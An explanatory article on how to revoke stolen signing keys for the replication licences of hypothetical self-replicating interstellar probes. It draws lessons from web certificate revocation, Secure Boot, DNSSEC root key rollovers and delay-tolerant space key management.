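# Revoking compromised replication keys when messages take centuries to arrive

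## What is a replication licence, and what does it mean to revoke a key?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from the material it finds at its destination. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, whose theory of self-replicating machines underlies the idea. Its appeal is mostly economic, because the civilization that launches the first probe pays only for that one, and the copies (and their copies) then explore star after star at no further cost. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) is an early study of whether such a machine was feasible.

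Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes such probes as hypothetical, and people still disagree about how far off they are. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers self-replication a near-term capability for humanity. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, is more sceptical, and complains that people who discuss these probes tend to treat replication as a systems problem.

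The standard worry about self-replicating probes is that the copying might not stop. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no prudent civilization would build them. As Ellery summarises the argument, probes that copied without limit would consume the Galaxy within about 150 generations, and the resulting 10⁴⁷ or so probes would then cannibalise one another. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, responds with a point that Frank Tipler had already made in the paper Sagan and Newman were answering. Unlike evolution, engineers have foresight and can design restrictions into a machine so deeply that a mutated copy never works. Wiley thinks a simple checksum might be enough (a short number computed from the blueprint, which stops matching if the blueprint changes).

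A checksum guards against accidents, but it can't stop a working probe that keeps copying after its makers have changed their minds, or one that somebody else has ordered to copy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that a civilization may forbid open-ended replication and still allow bounded replication. Such a rule requires a way to tell permitted copying from the rest, such as a replication licence, which is a signed message that permits a probe to make copies under stated limits. A part of the probe called the verifier checks the message and blocks copying if the check fails. The origin, meaning the civilization or authority that launched the first probes, signs the licences with a secret key. If somebody steals that key, the origin has to revoke it, and at interstellar distances the revocation may take centuries to arrive.

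### Earlier ways of limiting replicators

Most earlier proposals limit replication with a count, a supply line or a signal. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, the National Space Society's copy of a NASA summer study, contains two of the oldest. It suggests a cutoff command in the factory's "genetic" instructions that counts generations and stops replication at the last one, and a signal from Earth that cuts power on the main bus.

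Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, stores the generation count as a tail of blank cells at the end of the machine's memory. The machine removes one cell each time it starts a new generation, much as the telomeres at the ends of chromosomes shorten with each cell division. With two offspring per generation, Ellery gets about 1.5 million machines after thirteen generations and 424 billion after twenty-four. (The two figures are calculated differently, since 3¹³ is 1.6 million, while 424 billion is the sum of all the powers of three up to 3²⁴.) The weak point is a second counter, which limits each parent to two offspring. If it malfunctions, the parent keeps copying itself, and Ellery compares the result to cancer.

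A counter of this kind holds no secret that a thief could steal, but its makers fix it at launch and cannot extend or cancel it afterwards.

Controlling replication through supply lines works well near Earth. Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, would keep a lunar replicator dependent on sodium and chlorine from Earth, and on tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central depot at the lunar south pole. Cutting off either supply would stop the copying. In the 2022 paper, Ellery concedes that this method does not suit an interstellar probe, which uses whatever materials it finds. A probe that had to bring its microchips from home would be an exception, since copying would end when the stock ran out.

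The best-known signal-based proposal is the broadcast architecture. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a replicator that carries no description of itself and receives its assembly instructions one by one from outside. It is safe because its makers can stop it from replicating by withholding those instructions. Freitas and Merkle also discuss an external veto, using the rules of BattleBots, the televised robot fights, as an example: a robot's motors and weapons must lose power within one second after the remote-control transmitter stops. A probe 300 light-years away would not detect the loss of signal until 300 years after the transmitter stopped.

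Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, which grew out of a 1999 workshop on molecular nanotechnology, contain several ingredients of a licence. They recommend encrypted instruction sets, audit trails for replication, devices that need broadcast transmissions to replicate, and "programming termination dates into devices". Encrypting a blueprint means that a copying error scrambles it and a pirate cannot read it. Freitas and Merkle quote the physicist Freeman Dyson, who found the use of encryption to prevent hijacking the most interesting idea in the document. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, later combined two of the ingredients in a machine that carries no instructions and receives encrypted ones by broadcast. But encryption hides a message, and a licence needs proof of who sent it. The Guidelines do not cover signatures or what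 should happen if a key leaks.

For starprobes, Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, proposed something close to a licence that lapses. Every 100 years, the first colonies of probes ask Earth, "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years pass without a yes, they stop building probes and tell the colonies they founded to do the same. Barlow warns that software updates by radio would expose the colonies to computer viruses, but does not say how a colony would tell a genuine yes from a forged one.

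### Keys, signatures and certificates

Digital signatures solve that problem. The signer generates two matching numbers, a private key and a public key, and uses the private key and a message to compute a third number, called the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the message and signature belong together, and the check fails if somebody alters even one character of the message. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing, so a probe can carry the public key openly.

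The usual scheme, familiar from the web, has two levels of keys. The origin keeps the private half of a root key locked away, and every probe carries the public half from launch. The origin uses the root key only to sign certificates, each stating that the public half of another key, the issuing key, is valid for a given purpose between given dates. The private half of the issuing key signs the everyday licences. A single key pair would be simpler, but the origin would have to bring out its only private key for every licence, and each use is an opportunity for theft.

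Each licence travels with its certificate. The verifier checks the certificate against the root public key, then uses the issuing public key in the certificate to check the licence. This is a chain of trust, and it can have more links. It lets a probe accept licences from an issuing key that the origin created centuries after launch.

The closest existing design to a replication licence is for computer chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes chips that run only with a licence from a regulator. The licence is a small file containing the chip's device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks that the device number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the signature is valid under the regulator's public key in its firmware. *Hardware-Enabled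 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the same kind of licence. In both designs, the licence expires after a permitted amount of work rather than on a calendar date.

For a probe, copies take the place of clock cycles, and dates become important. A plausible licence might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
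| Who may copy | Probe 4117 | Any probe that receives the message can use it |
| Licence number | 12 | The probe can use the same licence repeatedly |
| How many copies | 2 | One permission allows unlimited copying |
| May the copies copy? | No, each needs its own licence | Growth continues on the parent's permission |
| From when | Year 3000 after launch | A licence sent in advance works at once |
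| Until when | Year 3050 | An unused licence stays good for ever |
| Signed by | Issuing key 7, certificate attached | The verifier cannot link the licence to the root key |
| Signature | A long number | Anyone can write a licence |

The first row omits a difficulty that arises for probes but not for chips. Petrie wants each chip to have a device number that is very hard to change, because otherwise one licence could serve thousands of chips. But probes copy themselves, and an exact copy would include the parent's number and any licence the parent had not finished using. Each new probe therefore needs a new number when it is built. Otherwise, a licence for two copies would let every descendant make two copies.

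### Misuse, theft and withdrawal

How bad a breach is depends on what the wrong person has obtained. In the mildest case, whoever controls a probe uses a genuine licence to make copies that the origin no longer wants. The licence limits the damage, in the example to two copies by one probe before year 3050. The origin can withdraw that licence without affecting the others.

Theft of an issuing key is far worse, because the thief can write new licences for any probe and any number of copies, and verifiers will accept them as real. The origin has to revoke the key itself. That also cancels every honest licence the key signed, so the origin must issue replacements under a new key.

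A thief with the root key can certify new issuing keys and sign notices that revoke the origin's. The verifier cannot then tell the origin from the thief, and no message over the same chain can repair the damage. To recover, the origin would need a second root key whose public half it had installed before launch, or it would have to send replacement hardware. As a precaution, Petrie suggests that a chip might require signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them such as two thirds, so that stealing one key would not be enough.

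To revoke a key or licence is to announce, before its end date, that it must no longer count. Expiry is the end of its validity on a date the signer set in advance. A bank card expires on the date printed on its face, but the bank can revoke it earlier by sending out a notice that it has been stolen. The notice works only if it reaches the shop where the thief tries to pay. The printed date needs no notice, but the shop's clock must be right. Revocation already works badly on Earth, where messages take a fraction of a second.

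A thief who steals an issuing key can put any end date on the licences they forge, but they can't change the end date on the key's certificate, because only the root key can sign that. Short-lived keys therefore protect against theft much better than short licences, which do little on their own. This is the reasoning behind period keys, which verifiers accept only during one fixed stretch of dates. The exposure window is the time during which a probe would accept licences forged with a stolen key. It closes when the probe learns of the revocation or when the certificate expires, whichever comes first.

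### The attacker and the running example

The most important case for probes is the theft of an issuing key. Suppose the attacker has this key and can transmit to the probes, but does not have the root key. Suppose also that nobody can forge a signature without the private key, and that each probe's verifier works as designed.

These last two suppositions are generous. Signature schemes rest on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and someone may find a way during the thousands of years a probe runs. Assuming that the verifier stays intact is even more generous. In the study that NSS hosts, the NASA team observed that a machine skilled enough to repair itself could probably also rewire itself. The team concluded that the simplest machine able to find and get round a disabling mechanism inside itself would at least have to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its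 own programs and reconfigure its own hardware. A probe needs some of these abilities just to do its job. Barlow suggests that it might be desirable to limit the intelligence of such probes even if their makers could make them as intelligent as humans.

People could also tamper with probes. The NASA team imagined "mule" factories, sold without the software they need to replicate, and expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore it. A probe with a missing or broken verifier can copy itself without any licence. Revoking keys has no effect on it, so stopping it requires other defences.

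The following round figures are illustrative, and they make the trade-offs easier to follow:

- A population of probes operates 300 light-years from the origin.
- Probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so the first of them took 3,000 years to get there.
- Where nothing prevents it, the number of probes can double every 50 years.
- The origin notices the theft of an issuing key 10 years after it happens.

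The speed is at the fast end of what the literature assumes. Barlow assumes a hundredth of light speed and notes that many other proposals assume a tenth. Estimates of copying time vary much more. Barlow allows 1,000 years between a probe's arrival and the launch of its offspring, and reports that Freitas's factory would make one new probe every 500 years, whereas the lunar factory in the NASA study copies its own mass in a year. The fifty-year doubling time falls between these, and a faster doubling would make each year of exposure more damaging. The ten years is a guess at how long a careful thief could go unnoticed.

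## Why does certificate revocation fail on Earth?

People have tried hardest to make revocation work on the web. Every secure website has a certificate, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that ties the site's name to its public key. The authority corresponds to the origin. The web browser corresponds to the verifier and follows the chain of trust up to a root key that came with its software. A thief who copies a site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless a revocation reaches users first.

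A revocation protects people only if five things happen in order: someone notices the theft, the key's owner asks the authority to revoke the certificate, the authority publishes the revocation, the revocation reaches the browser, and the browser checks it and refuses the certificate. Each step has failed in practice, and researchers have measured most of the failures.

### Noticing a theft and reporting it

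Copying a key leaves the original where it was, so the owner may notice nothing. The best-known example is Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL software that became public in April 2014, after the faulty code had been in use for about two years. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a web server's memory, sometimes including the private key, and the attack left no trace in ordinary logs. Owners of affected sites could not tell whether anyone had taken their keys, so the safe course was to get a new key and certificate and revoke the old certificate.

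*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome et al., 2015) cites an earlier study which found that a month after the Heartbleed bug was announced, only about 13% of the owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so. Cost may have deterred a few of them, since StartCom gave certificates away but charged $24.90 to revoke one.

Liu and colleagues then followed the whole process from website to browser. They extracted about five million valid website certificates from 74 scans of every internet address in the older IPv4 system, made between October 2013 and March 2015. From October 2014 they checked daily whether these certificates had been revoked. By the end, authorities had revoked over 8% of unexpired certificates, up from about 1% before Heartbleed. *Let's Revoke*, by Smith, Dickinson and Seamons, puts the peak at nearly 11%. But owners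 soon went back to revoking certificates as rarely as before, although many vulnerable ones were still in use. Some owners had a certificate revoked but forgot to install the replacement everywhere. About 0.6% of the certificates that servers were still presenting had already been revoked, including one on an Apple server and one at the US government's trade.gov.

With probes, the origin is both owner and authority, so it doesn't have to persuade a separate owner to request revocation. The origin would still have to notice the theft, which may take longer than the ten years in the running example if the thief uses the key sparingly.

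### Revocations that customers resist

Sometimes the authority itself discovers that it has issued certificates wrongly. Rules agreed between authorities and browser makers give it 24 hours to revoke them in the more serious cases and five days in others. In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, found that it had left out an underscore in one of the tests by which customers prove that they control a domain name. The mistake affected about 83,000 certificates and some 6,800 customers. Nobody had stolen a key, and the chance that anyone had exploited the mistake was tiny, but the 24-hour rule applied.

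Many customers could not meet the deadline because they installed certificates by hand on large numbers of machines or ran services for which any change needed weeks of notice. Alegeus, a company that processes health-benefit payments, obtained a court order that temporarily stopped DigiCert from revoking its certificates. DigiCert then gave operators of critical systems several more days.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates automatically, had faced a similar problem in 2020 because its software had failed to recheck whether domain owners still allowed it to issue certificates for them. It announced that it would revoke over 3 million certificates but revoked only 1.7 million, because revoking the rest would have broken too many working websites. Korzhitskii and Carlsson were already tracking 49 million certificates that were about to expire, and in *Revocation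 Statuses on the Internet* (2021) they counted 297,000 of these that were on the published list of affected certificates but that Let's Encrypt never revoked.

In both cases the revocation burdened honest users, and they pushed back. The origin would face worse pressure of the same kind, because it would have to replace every honest licence signed with the issuing key, perhaps only on suspicion of theft.

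### Lists and queries

An authority can publish revocations in two ways. The older is the certificate revocation list, or CRL, a signed file containing the serial number of every certificate the authority has revoked. The file includes dates that show when a browser needs a newer copy. Each entry takes only about 38 bytes, but the lists of busy authorities grow long. Liu and colleagues collected 2,800 lists and found that the typical certificate's list was 51 KB. The largest, from Apple, had more than 2.6 million entries and took up 76 MB. A browser that checked the list would have to download it before opening the page, and saving a copy helped little, since 95% of the lists went out of date within a day. Long lists were also expensive to distribute. According to Smith and colleagues, the network company Cloudflare estimated that the extra traffic for one list enlarged after Heartbleed cost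 $400,000 a month.

The alternative is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser asks the authority about a single certificate and gets back a short signed answer ("good", "revoked" or "unknown") with the dates between which it holds. The exchange usually takes less than 1 KB and a quarter of a second. But the authority learns which sites each user visits, and its servers have to be available all the time.

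Certificate revocation can fail because the servers that report whether a certificate has been revoked are sometimes unreachable. For *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018), Chung, Lok and colleagues sent hourly queries to 536 of these servers from six places around the world for a little over four months. On average 1.7% of the requests failed, and 211 servers had at least one outage. A two-hour failure at the authority Comodo left users in some regions unable to check the certificates of about 163,000 popular websites.

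Chung and colleagues also found that eleven servers gave answers valid for more than a month, and one gave answers valid for 1,251 days. A browser that saved a 1,251-day answer the day before a key was stolen could keep trusting the certificate for more than three years. An attacker can also save an old "good" answer and replay it until it expires. The signature proves who wrote the answer, but the browser has to check the dates to know whether it is still current, so a revocation check already depends on a clock.

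Liu and colleagues found that a few website certificates, 4,384 in all, listed neither a CRL nor an OCSP server, so they could not be revoked. They also found 18 such certificates belonging to certificate authorities, which is worse because the key behind any of those could sign certificates for any website.

Even a properly published revocation doesn't last. Korzhitskii and Carlsson checked revoked certificates for 100 days after they expired. Let's Encrypt dropped all its revocation records within three days, and 589 certificates from other authorities changed from "revoked" back to "good". Deleting old records saves space and does no harm as long as every client rejects expired certificates, but it is dangerous for a device with a wrong clock. If an attacker set the device's date back, an expired certificate would look current, and the record of its revocation would be gone. A probe that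 deleted its records of revoked keys after their end dates to save memory would face the same risk.

### Why browsers fail open

If a revocation check gets no answer, the browser can fail closed and refuse the page, or fail open and load it anyway. Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome browser, tested what browsers did and reported the result in *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog, ImperialViolet. He routed their traffic through a small program that let secure connections pass and returned an error for everything else, including every revocation check. Internet Explorer showed no sign of trouble. Firefox loaded the page but dropped the special marking it gave to sites with more thoroughly vetted certificates. Chrome showed a small warning that Langley expected most people to ignore.

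Four years later Liu and colleagues ran a more thorough test on 30 combinations of browser and operating system, using 244 different arrangements of certificates and failures. When the status of a website's certificate was unavailable, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted the certificate. No mobile browser checked any certificate for revocation.

Failing open defeats the purpose of the check because an attacker who can impersonate a site can often block the check too. To use a stolen website key, a thief must get between a user and the real site. A thief close to the website can attack all its users but probably can't interfere with their traffic to the authority, so they still learn of the revocation. A thief close to the user, for instance on the same open wireless network, controls all the user's traffic and can block the revocation check as easily as impersonate the site. Langley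 compared a check that fails open to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". In the running example, the thief transmits to the probes and may well be much nearer to them than the origin is. If so, the thief is in the same position as an attacker close to the user, where blocking or drowning out a revocation is easiest.

Browser makers knew this and failed open anyway. Langley argued that if browsers failed closed, a six-hour outage at a large authority would shut off much of the secure web, and sites might give up on encryption. Liu and colleagues disagreed because they thought refusing the page would inform users better and push authorities to run reliable servers. They also pointed out that ordinary content networks could distribute the signed answers. The outages that Chung and colleagues recorded suggest that Langley's worry was realistic at the time, but they also show that the unreliable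 servers belonged to a limited number of authorities, which could have fixed them. Langley preferred to drop revocation and use certificates that last only a few days.

### Must-staple and the end of OCSP

Engineers then tried to make failing closed bearable with OCSP stapling, in which the site's server fetches the signed "good" answer from the authority ahead of time and sends it to the browser with the certificate. The browser no longer has to contact the authority, so the authority doesn't learn who visits the site. But a thief can leave the answer out, and a browser that fails open still accepts the certificate.

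The remedy for that was a certificate extension nicknamed must-staple. It requires a fresh "good" answer from the authority to accompany the certificate, and the browser must refuse the connection if there is none. Because this requirement is part of the signed certificate, a thief can't remove it. Must-staple is the web's closest equivalent to a licence that is valid only with a recent confirmation from home.

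Hardly any certificates used the must-staple extension. Chung and colleagues found it in 29,709 of 113 million valid certificates, about 0.03%. Firefox was the only major browser that enforced it, and its iPhone version did not. Apache and Nginx, the two common web servers they tested, both handled stapling incorrectly, so a site could fail to deliver a revocation status that the authority had available. An owner who chose must-staple therefore risked taking the site offline in return for protection in one browser.

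In *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt gave up on both must-staple and OCSP. It stopped accepting must-staple requests in stages between January and May 2025, and set 6 August 2025 as the date for turning off its OCSP servers. Its main reason was privacy, since the servers receive a record of who visits which site and a court could force an authority to keep it. It also said that running the service had taken considerable resources every year, that must-staple had not won wide browser support after many years, and that stapling in popular web servers still carried serious risks of downtime.

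### Lists that arrive before anyone needs them

Let's Encrypt now relies on CRLs alone, a method that looked hopeless in 2015. This works because browser makers collect the lists from all authorities, compress them, and send the result to every copy of the browser in advance, so browsers no longer fetch the lists one by one as they open pages. An attacker on the user's network therefore has no check to block during the attack, though one who could block every update for weeks would still keep the browser's revocation data out of date.

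Early revocation lists that browser makers sent to their browsers covered very few revoked certificates. Google limits Chrome's list, CRLSet, to 250 KB, enough for about 40,000 certificates. Liu and colleagues found that only 0.35% of all revocations had ever appeared in it. Mozilla's first list for Firefox, OneCRL, covered only the certificates of certificate authorities, whose keys do the most damage if stolen.

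A design called CRLite covers nearly all certificates. It uses Bloom filters, which store a set of items in very little space. A Bloom filter never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes reports a false match. The maker of the list puts all revoked certificates into one filter, tests every valid certificate against it, and puts the false matches into a second filter. Revoked certificates that match the second filter by mistake go into a third, and the process repeats until no errors remain. The browser checks a certificate against the same series of filters and gets an exact answer. According to Smith and colleagues, the filters took up 10 MB in January 2017, with updates of about 580 KB a day. In 2025 Mozilla turned on a more compact version by default in desktop Firefox, with updates averaging roughly 300 KB a day.

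*Let's Revoke* proposes a simpler scheme that would also suit a machine with little memory. Each authority numbers the certificates that expire on a given date, starting from zero, and publishes one string of bits for that date. A 1 at position 24,561 means that certificate 24,561 is revoked. For 100,000 certificates the string needs at most 12.5 KB, and the client can discard it once the date has passed. In simulations, the daily download was 612 KB for a billion certificates. Replication licences already carry numbers, so the origin could publish the same kind of string for them.

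Both designs are of limited use against a stolen issuing key. CRLite works because public logs record practically every certificate on the web, so the maker of the list can test them all. The origin has no log of the licences a thief has forged, so it can't list them by number, and the thief can give a forgery the number of a genuine licence. A list of individual licences therefore helps only when somebody misuses a genuine one. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had this problem in 2011, when intruders used its systems to sign hundreds of false certificates and its records turned out to be incomplete. Browser makers responded by distrusting all of the company's certificates, including the Dutch government's genuine ones.

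### Secure Boot

Secure Boot, a verifier built into personal computers, resembles a probe's verifier more closely than a browser does, because it has to decide whether to accept a program before the machine has any network connection. The firmware, the software built into the computer, stores one list of keys and program fingerprints that it accepts and another, called the dbx, of those it must refuse. At startup, it checks the program that loads the operating system against both lists. Additions to the dbx must be signed with a key that the firmware already holds, and they normally arrive with operating-system updates, so a computer that stays offline keeps its old list.

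Firmware typically sets aside only about 32 KB for its list of revoked software. In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a bug in the loader that most Linux systems use. Revoking the faulty versions took three certificates and about 150 fingerprints, which used up 10 KB, nearly a third of the space. Linux developers responded by giving each component of the loader a generation number. The machine now needs to store only the lowest generation it still accepts, and one short entry shuts out every older version. A probe could treat issuing keys the same way. An instruction to refuse all issuing keys numbered below 7 takes a few bytes, however many keys there have been. But whoever has the authority to raise the number can also shut out every honest key at once.

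Microsoft delayed one revocation even though the refusal list had space for it. In January 2022 it fixed a flaw in the Windows loader but did not add the old versions to the list, because many computers and recovery disks still depended on them. By October of that year criminals were selling malware called BlackLotus, which carried its own copy of an old loader. Secure Boot accepted the copy even on computers with all the latest fixes, because its Microsoft signature was still valid. Microsoft then spread the revocation over several years and left the first steps to administrators, since a computer that missed a step might not start.

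Expiry dates don't make up for failed revocation on PCs, because firmware generally ignores them. A computer's clock depends on a small battery, anyone at the keyboard can change the time, and enforcing the dates would leave healthy machines unable to start. Most Windows computers made before 2024 rely on certificates that Microsoft created in 2011, which began to expire in June 2026. Computers that never received the 2023 replacements still start, but they can't accept loaders signed only under the new certificates, and Microsoft can no longer send them new revocations. A thief with one of the 2011 keys could still use it against them. The end date in a replication licence likewise works only if the verifier enforces it, and then an error in the probe's clock can stop the probe from copying.

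### Withdrawing a root key

All the methods so far rely on a higher key that is still safe, but the root key has no key above it. The operators of DNSSEC have the most experience of replacing a root key. DNSSEC adds signatures to answers from the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Computers called resolvers look up names for users and check the signatures along a chain that ends at a single root key. Huston (2026) explains in *Rolling the Root Key* that no higher key can sign a successor to this key, so the old key has to sign the new one.

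*Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007) set out the rules that resolvers still follow for updating the keys they trust. A resolver stops trusting a key only when it receives a revocation signed with that same key. Suppose resolvers trust two root keys, A and B, and a thief has stolen B. The thief can revoke B, which does no harm, but cannot revoke A. If leaving a key off the published list were enough to cancel it, the thief could sign a list without A and lock the owner out. A revocation takes effect at once and is permanent.

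The thief might instead use B to introduce a new key of their own, C. A resolver therefore waits 30 days before trusting a new key, and cancels the process if every key that signed it is revoked in that time. The owner uses those 30 days to revoke B and introduce a replacement, signed with both A and B. The wait protects resolvers that check for updates at least every 15 days, because the owner's notice can reach them well before the 30 days end.

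StJohns acknowledged that an attacker who controls a resolver's connection can keep sending it lists signed with B alone and hide the revocation indefinitely, as can happen with browsers. The scheme also needs at least one key that the thief doesn't have. If every root key is stolen, somebody has to update every resolver by hand. StJohns recommended keeping one key in use and locking away a spare whose private half is rarely used. A probe's second root key would be a spare of this kind.

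The operators of the DNS root have replaced the key twice, and theft had nothing to do with it either time.

| | Key of 2010 replaced | Key of 2017 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| New key enters the root zone | July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
| Planned switch | 11 October 2017 | 11 October 2026 |
| Actual switch | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
| Old key revoked | 2019 | due 11 January 2027 |

Two weeks before the first planned switch to a new root key, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, postponed it. A new feature had begun to let resolvers report which keys they trusted, and some of the reports suggested that they lacked the new key. The reports were hard to interpret. According to Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, some resolvers reported trusting keys that had never existed in the root, and others reported the new key only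 some of the time. ICANN spent the extra year contacting software developers and operators who had not updated. *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (CircleID, 2017), written from the perspective of Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, noted that there was no urgent security reason to change the key, so ICANN could wait. It made the switch in October 2018 and reported minimal disruption. If the key had been stolen, ICANN would have had to choose at once between leaving resolvers exposed and cutting some of them off.

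The operators had planned to change the key every three years, but eight years passed before the next switch. The pandemic interrupted the ceremonies at which staff use the root key in person. The operators generated a replacement in 2023 but had to abandon it because the manufacturer had stopped supporting the secure hardware that held it. Huston adds that root keys stay in service so long partly because nobody has a quick way to get a new one into every resolver.

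No one can reliably tell which resolvers have the new key. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports trusted it. In April 2026, Huston had tested users' resolvers another way, by placing lookups inside online advertisements. Among users whose resolvers check signatures, the test found that fewer than 20% were behind a resolver that trusted the new key, and a stricter version found 12%. Huston thought the result improbable and blamed the test, which relies on an error code that prompts software to try again elsewhere. The operators could not know before the switch how many users it would cut off.

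The switch to the new key-signing key (KSK) went ahead on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned. It was still assessing reports that some systems were affected.

Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted the 2010 key in July 2026, although its owners had revoked it in 2019. Huston put the share at about 0.5% in March 2025, and suspects that some software packages still include the old key, so that new installations trust it again. A self-replicating probe could cause the same problem if it builds its copies from a blueprint that contains the list of keys trusted at launch. Each copy would start out trusting keys that its parent already rejects. To prevent this, the parent would have to write its current list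 of revocations into every copy, and the verifier would have to check that it did.

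## How much worse does light delay make revocation?

Spacecraft already have to check keys over links that are slow or missing. *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (Yasmin, Esteves-Verissimo and Shoker, 2026) describes how satellites in low Earth orbit do this. A satellite carries its own certificate and perhaps a few trusted root certificates, but it has no room for full revocation lists. To check an unfamiliar certificate properly, it waits until it next passes over an approved ground station, or sends the certificate down through a relay satellite. The paper proposes putting certificate authorities in orbit, but it doesn't cover deep space.

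Farther from Earth, the wait becomes the main problem. A signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, so a status query that takes a web browser a quarter of a second would take a spacecraft there about 8 to 48 minutes. Würbs, Baumgärtner and Wallum knew of no approved standard for managing keys in the Bundle Protocol, the store-and-forward system that space agencies plan to use for an internet across the solar system, when they wrote *DTN Key Management in a Security Context Agnostic Way* (2025).

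### Bulletins sent in advance

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Boeing designed Delay-Tolerant Key Administration (DTKA) for these conditions. *Architecture for Delay-Tolerant Key Administration* (Burleigh, Horres and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that operators plan contacts with spacecraft long ahead, so they can send every spacecraft its keys before it needs them. A group of authority computers, called key agents, collects new keys and revocations, agrees on a batch and broadcasts it as a bulletin.

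Each entry in a bulletin pairs a spacecraft with a public key and an effective time, the date from which the key is valid. The receiver checks a message against the newest key that was already in effect when the sender wrote it. Everybody therefore changes keys on the same date without exchanging any messages, provided the bulletin has arrived by then. The design assumes that it has, and that every spacecraft's clock drifts by no more than a few seconds.

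Bulletins carry serial numbers, so a spacecraft that holds numbers 41 and 43 can tell that it missed 42 and ask the key agents to resend it. Würbs and colleagues point out that the spacecraft can't detect the gap until the next bulletin arrives. Their prototype, built on the European Space Agency's Bundle Protocol software, instead sends a snapshot of all current keys every time, so any one snapshot makes up for earlier losses. They intend it for networks of fewer than 100 spacecraft, because snapshots grow with the number of keys. The origin would have few issuing keys to list, so it could easily repeat the whole list in every message to the probes.

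Effective times would work as well at 300 light-years as at Mars, because the origin could send the certificate for a new issuing key more than 300 years before the key came into use. A revocation can't be sent early in the same way, because nobody knows in advance when a key will be stolen. In DTKA, a human operator has to log in to a key agent, select the compromised key and order its revocation, which then goes out in a bulletin. The European prototype also waits for an operator, then sends the notice at once and includes the change in the next snapshot. In both designs, the revocation reaches a probe no sooner than one full light delay after the operator acts.

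DTKA also guards against theft from the authority itself. In one example, each of eight key agents broadcasts a few overlapping pieces of the bulletin, and a receiver needs pieces from at least five agents to rebuild it. NASA's *DTKA, a Prototype Implementation of Delay-Tolerant Security Key Distribution* says that in most configurations an attacker who controlled two of the machines still could not fake a bulletin. In an example from slides the designers showed at the IETF, which sets internet standards, two agents are enough to revoke a key, but registering one takes more. A low threshold for revocation makes sense for probes too, since wrongly stopping some copying is safer than wrongly starting it. However, the key agents have to be less than a light-second apart, so they could not be spread across different star systems. The draft expired in March 2019 without becoming a standard, though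 the space-networking package ION-DTN includes a working version.

### An authority on every planet

Burleigh and colleagues thought that the web's revocation methods could not work in space because they depend on quick answers from a distant authority. In *KEYSPACE*, Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues (2024) argued instead that ordinary revocation lists and status queries would work if every part of the network had its own authority, and they built a simulator to test this.

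Their main network has 66 satellites and 256 ground stations at Earth, 8 satellites and 12 stations at the Moon, and 66 satellites and 12 stations at Mars. Three ground stations on Earth connect these parts through relay satellites, which regularly pass out of view. When the only authority was on Earth, checking certificates added a lot of time to a first contact. Giving each part of the network its own authority cut the average overhead of a status query by a factor of about 24.

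In the revocation test, a thief has stolen the key of an ordinary user of the network and controls at least one satellite. Smailes and colleagues measured coverage time, which is how long after a revocation is issued the thief can still send a message that somebody in a given part of the network will accept. It is negative when the message has to be sent before the revocation. For example, if an authority on Earth revokes a key that a thief is using at Mars, a forged message has to leave Mars several minutes before the revocation to reach anyone on Earth in time. The average over all combinations of places was about −105 seconds. The worst case was 1,439 seconds (24 minutes), about the longest one-way delay between Earth and Mars. It occurs when the thief is close to the victims and the revoking authority is far from both.

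Stapling, where the sender attaches a recent "good" answer to the message, did much worse on average, at 1,366 seconds. The thief can collect "good" answers from a nearby authority until the revocation gets there. When the receiver checks instead, the revocation has the forged message's whole flight time to arrive. A confirmation from home sent with a replication licence would have the same weakness, and at 300 light-years it would be at least 300 years old on arrival.

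Smailes and colleagues then let the thief jam the radio links. Jamming around an authority made almost no difference. Jamming the relays so that half of all messages were lost raised the average coverage time to 2,670 seconds and the worst case to 6,460 seconds, nearly two hours. Their remedy is for each relay to drop any message that uses a revoked key. *Architecture for a Delay-and-Disruption Tolerant Public-Key Distribution Network (PKDN)* (Viswanathan and Templin, 2015) had already proposed routers that do this. In the configuration that Smailes and colleagues recommend, filtering at the relays cut the average under heavy jamming from 3,897 seconds to 696, and the worst case from 5,043 to 3,603.

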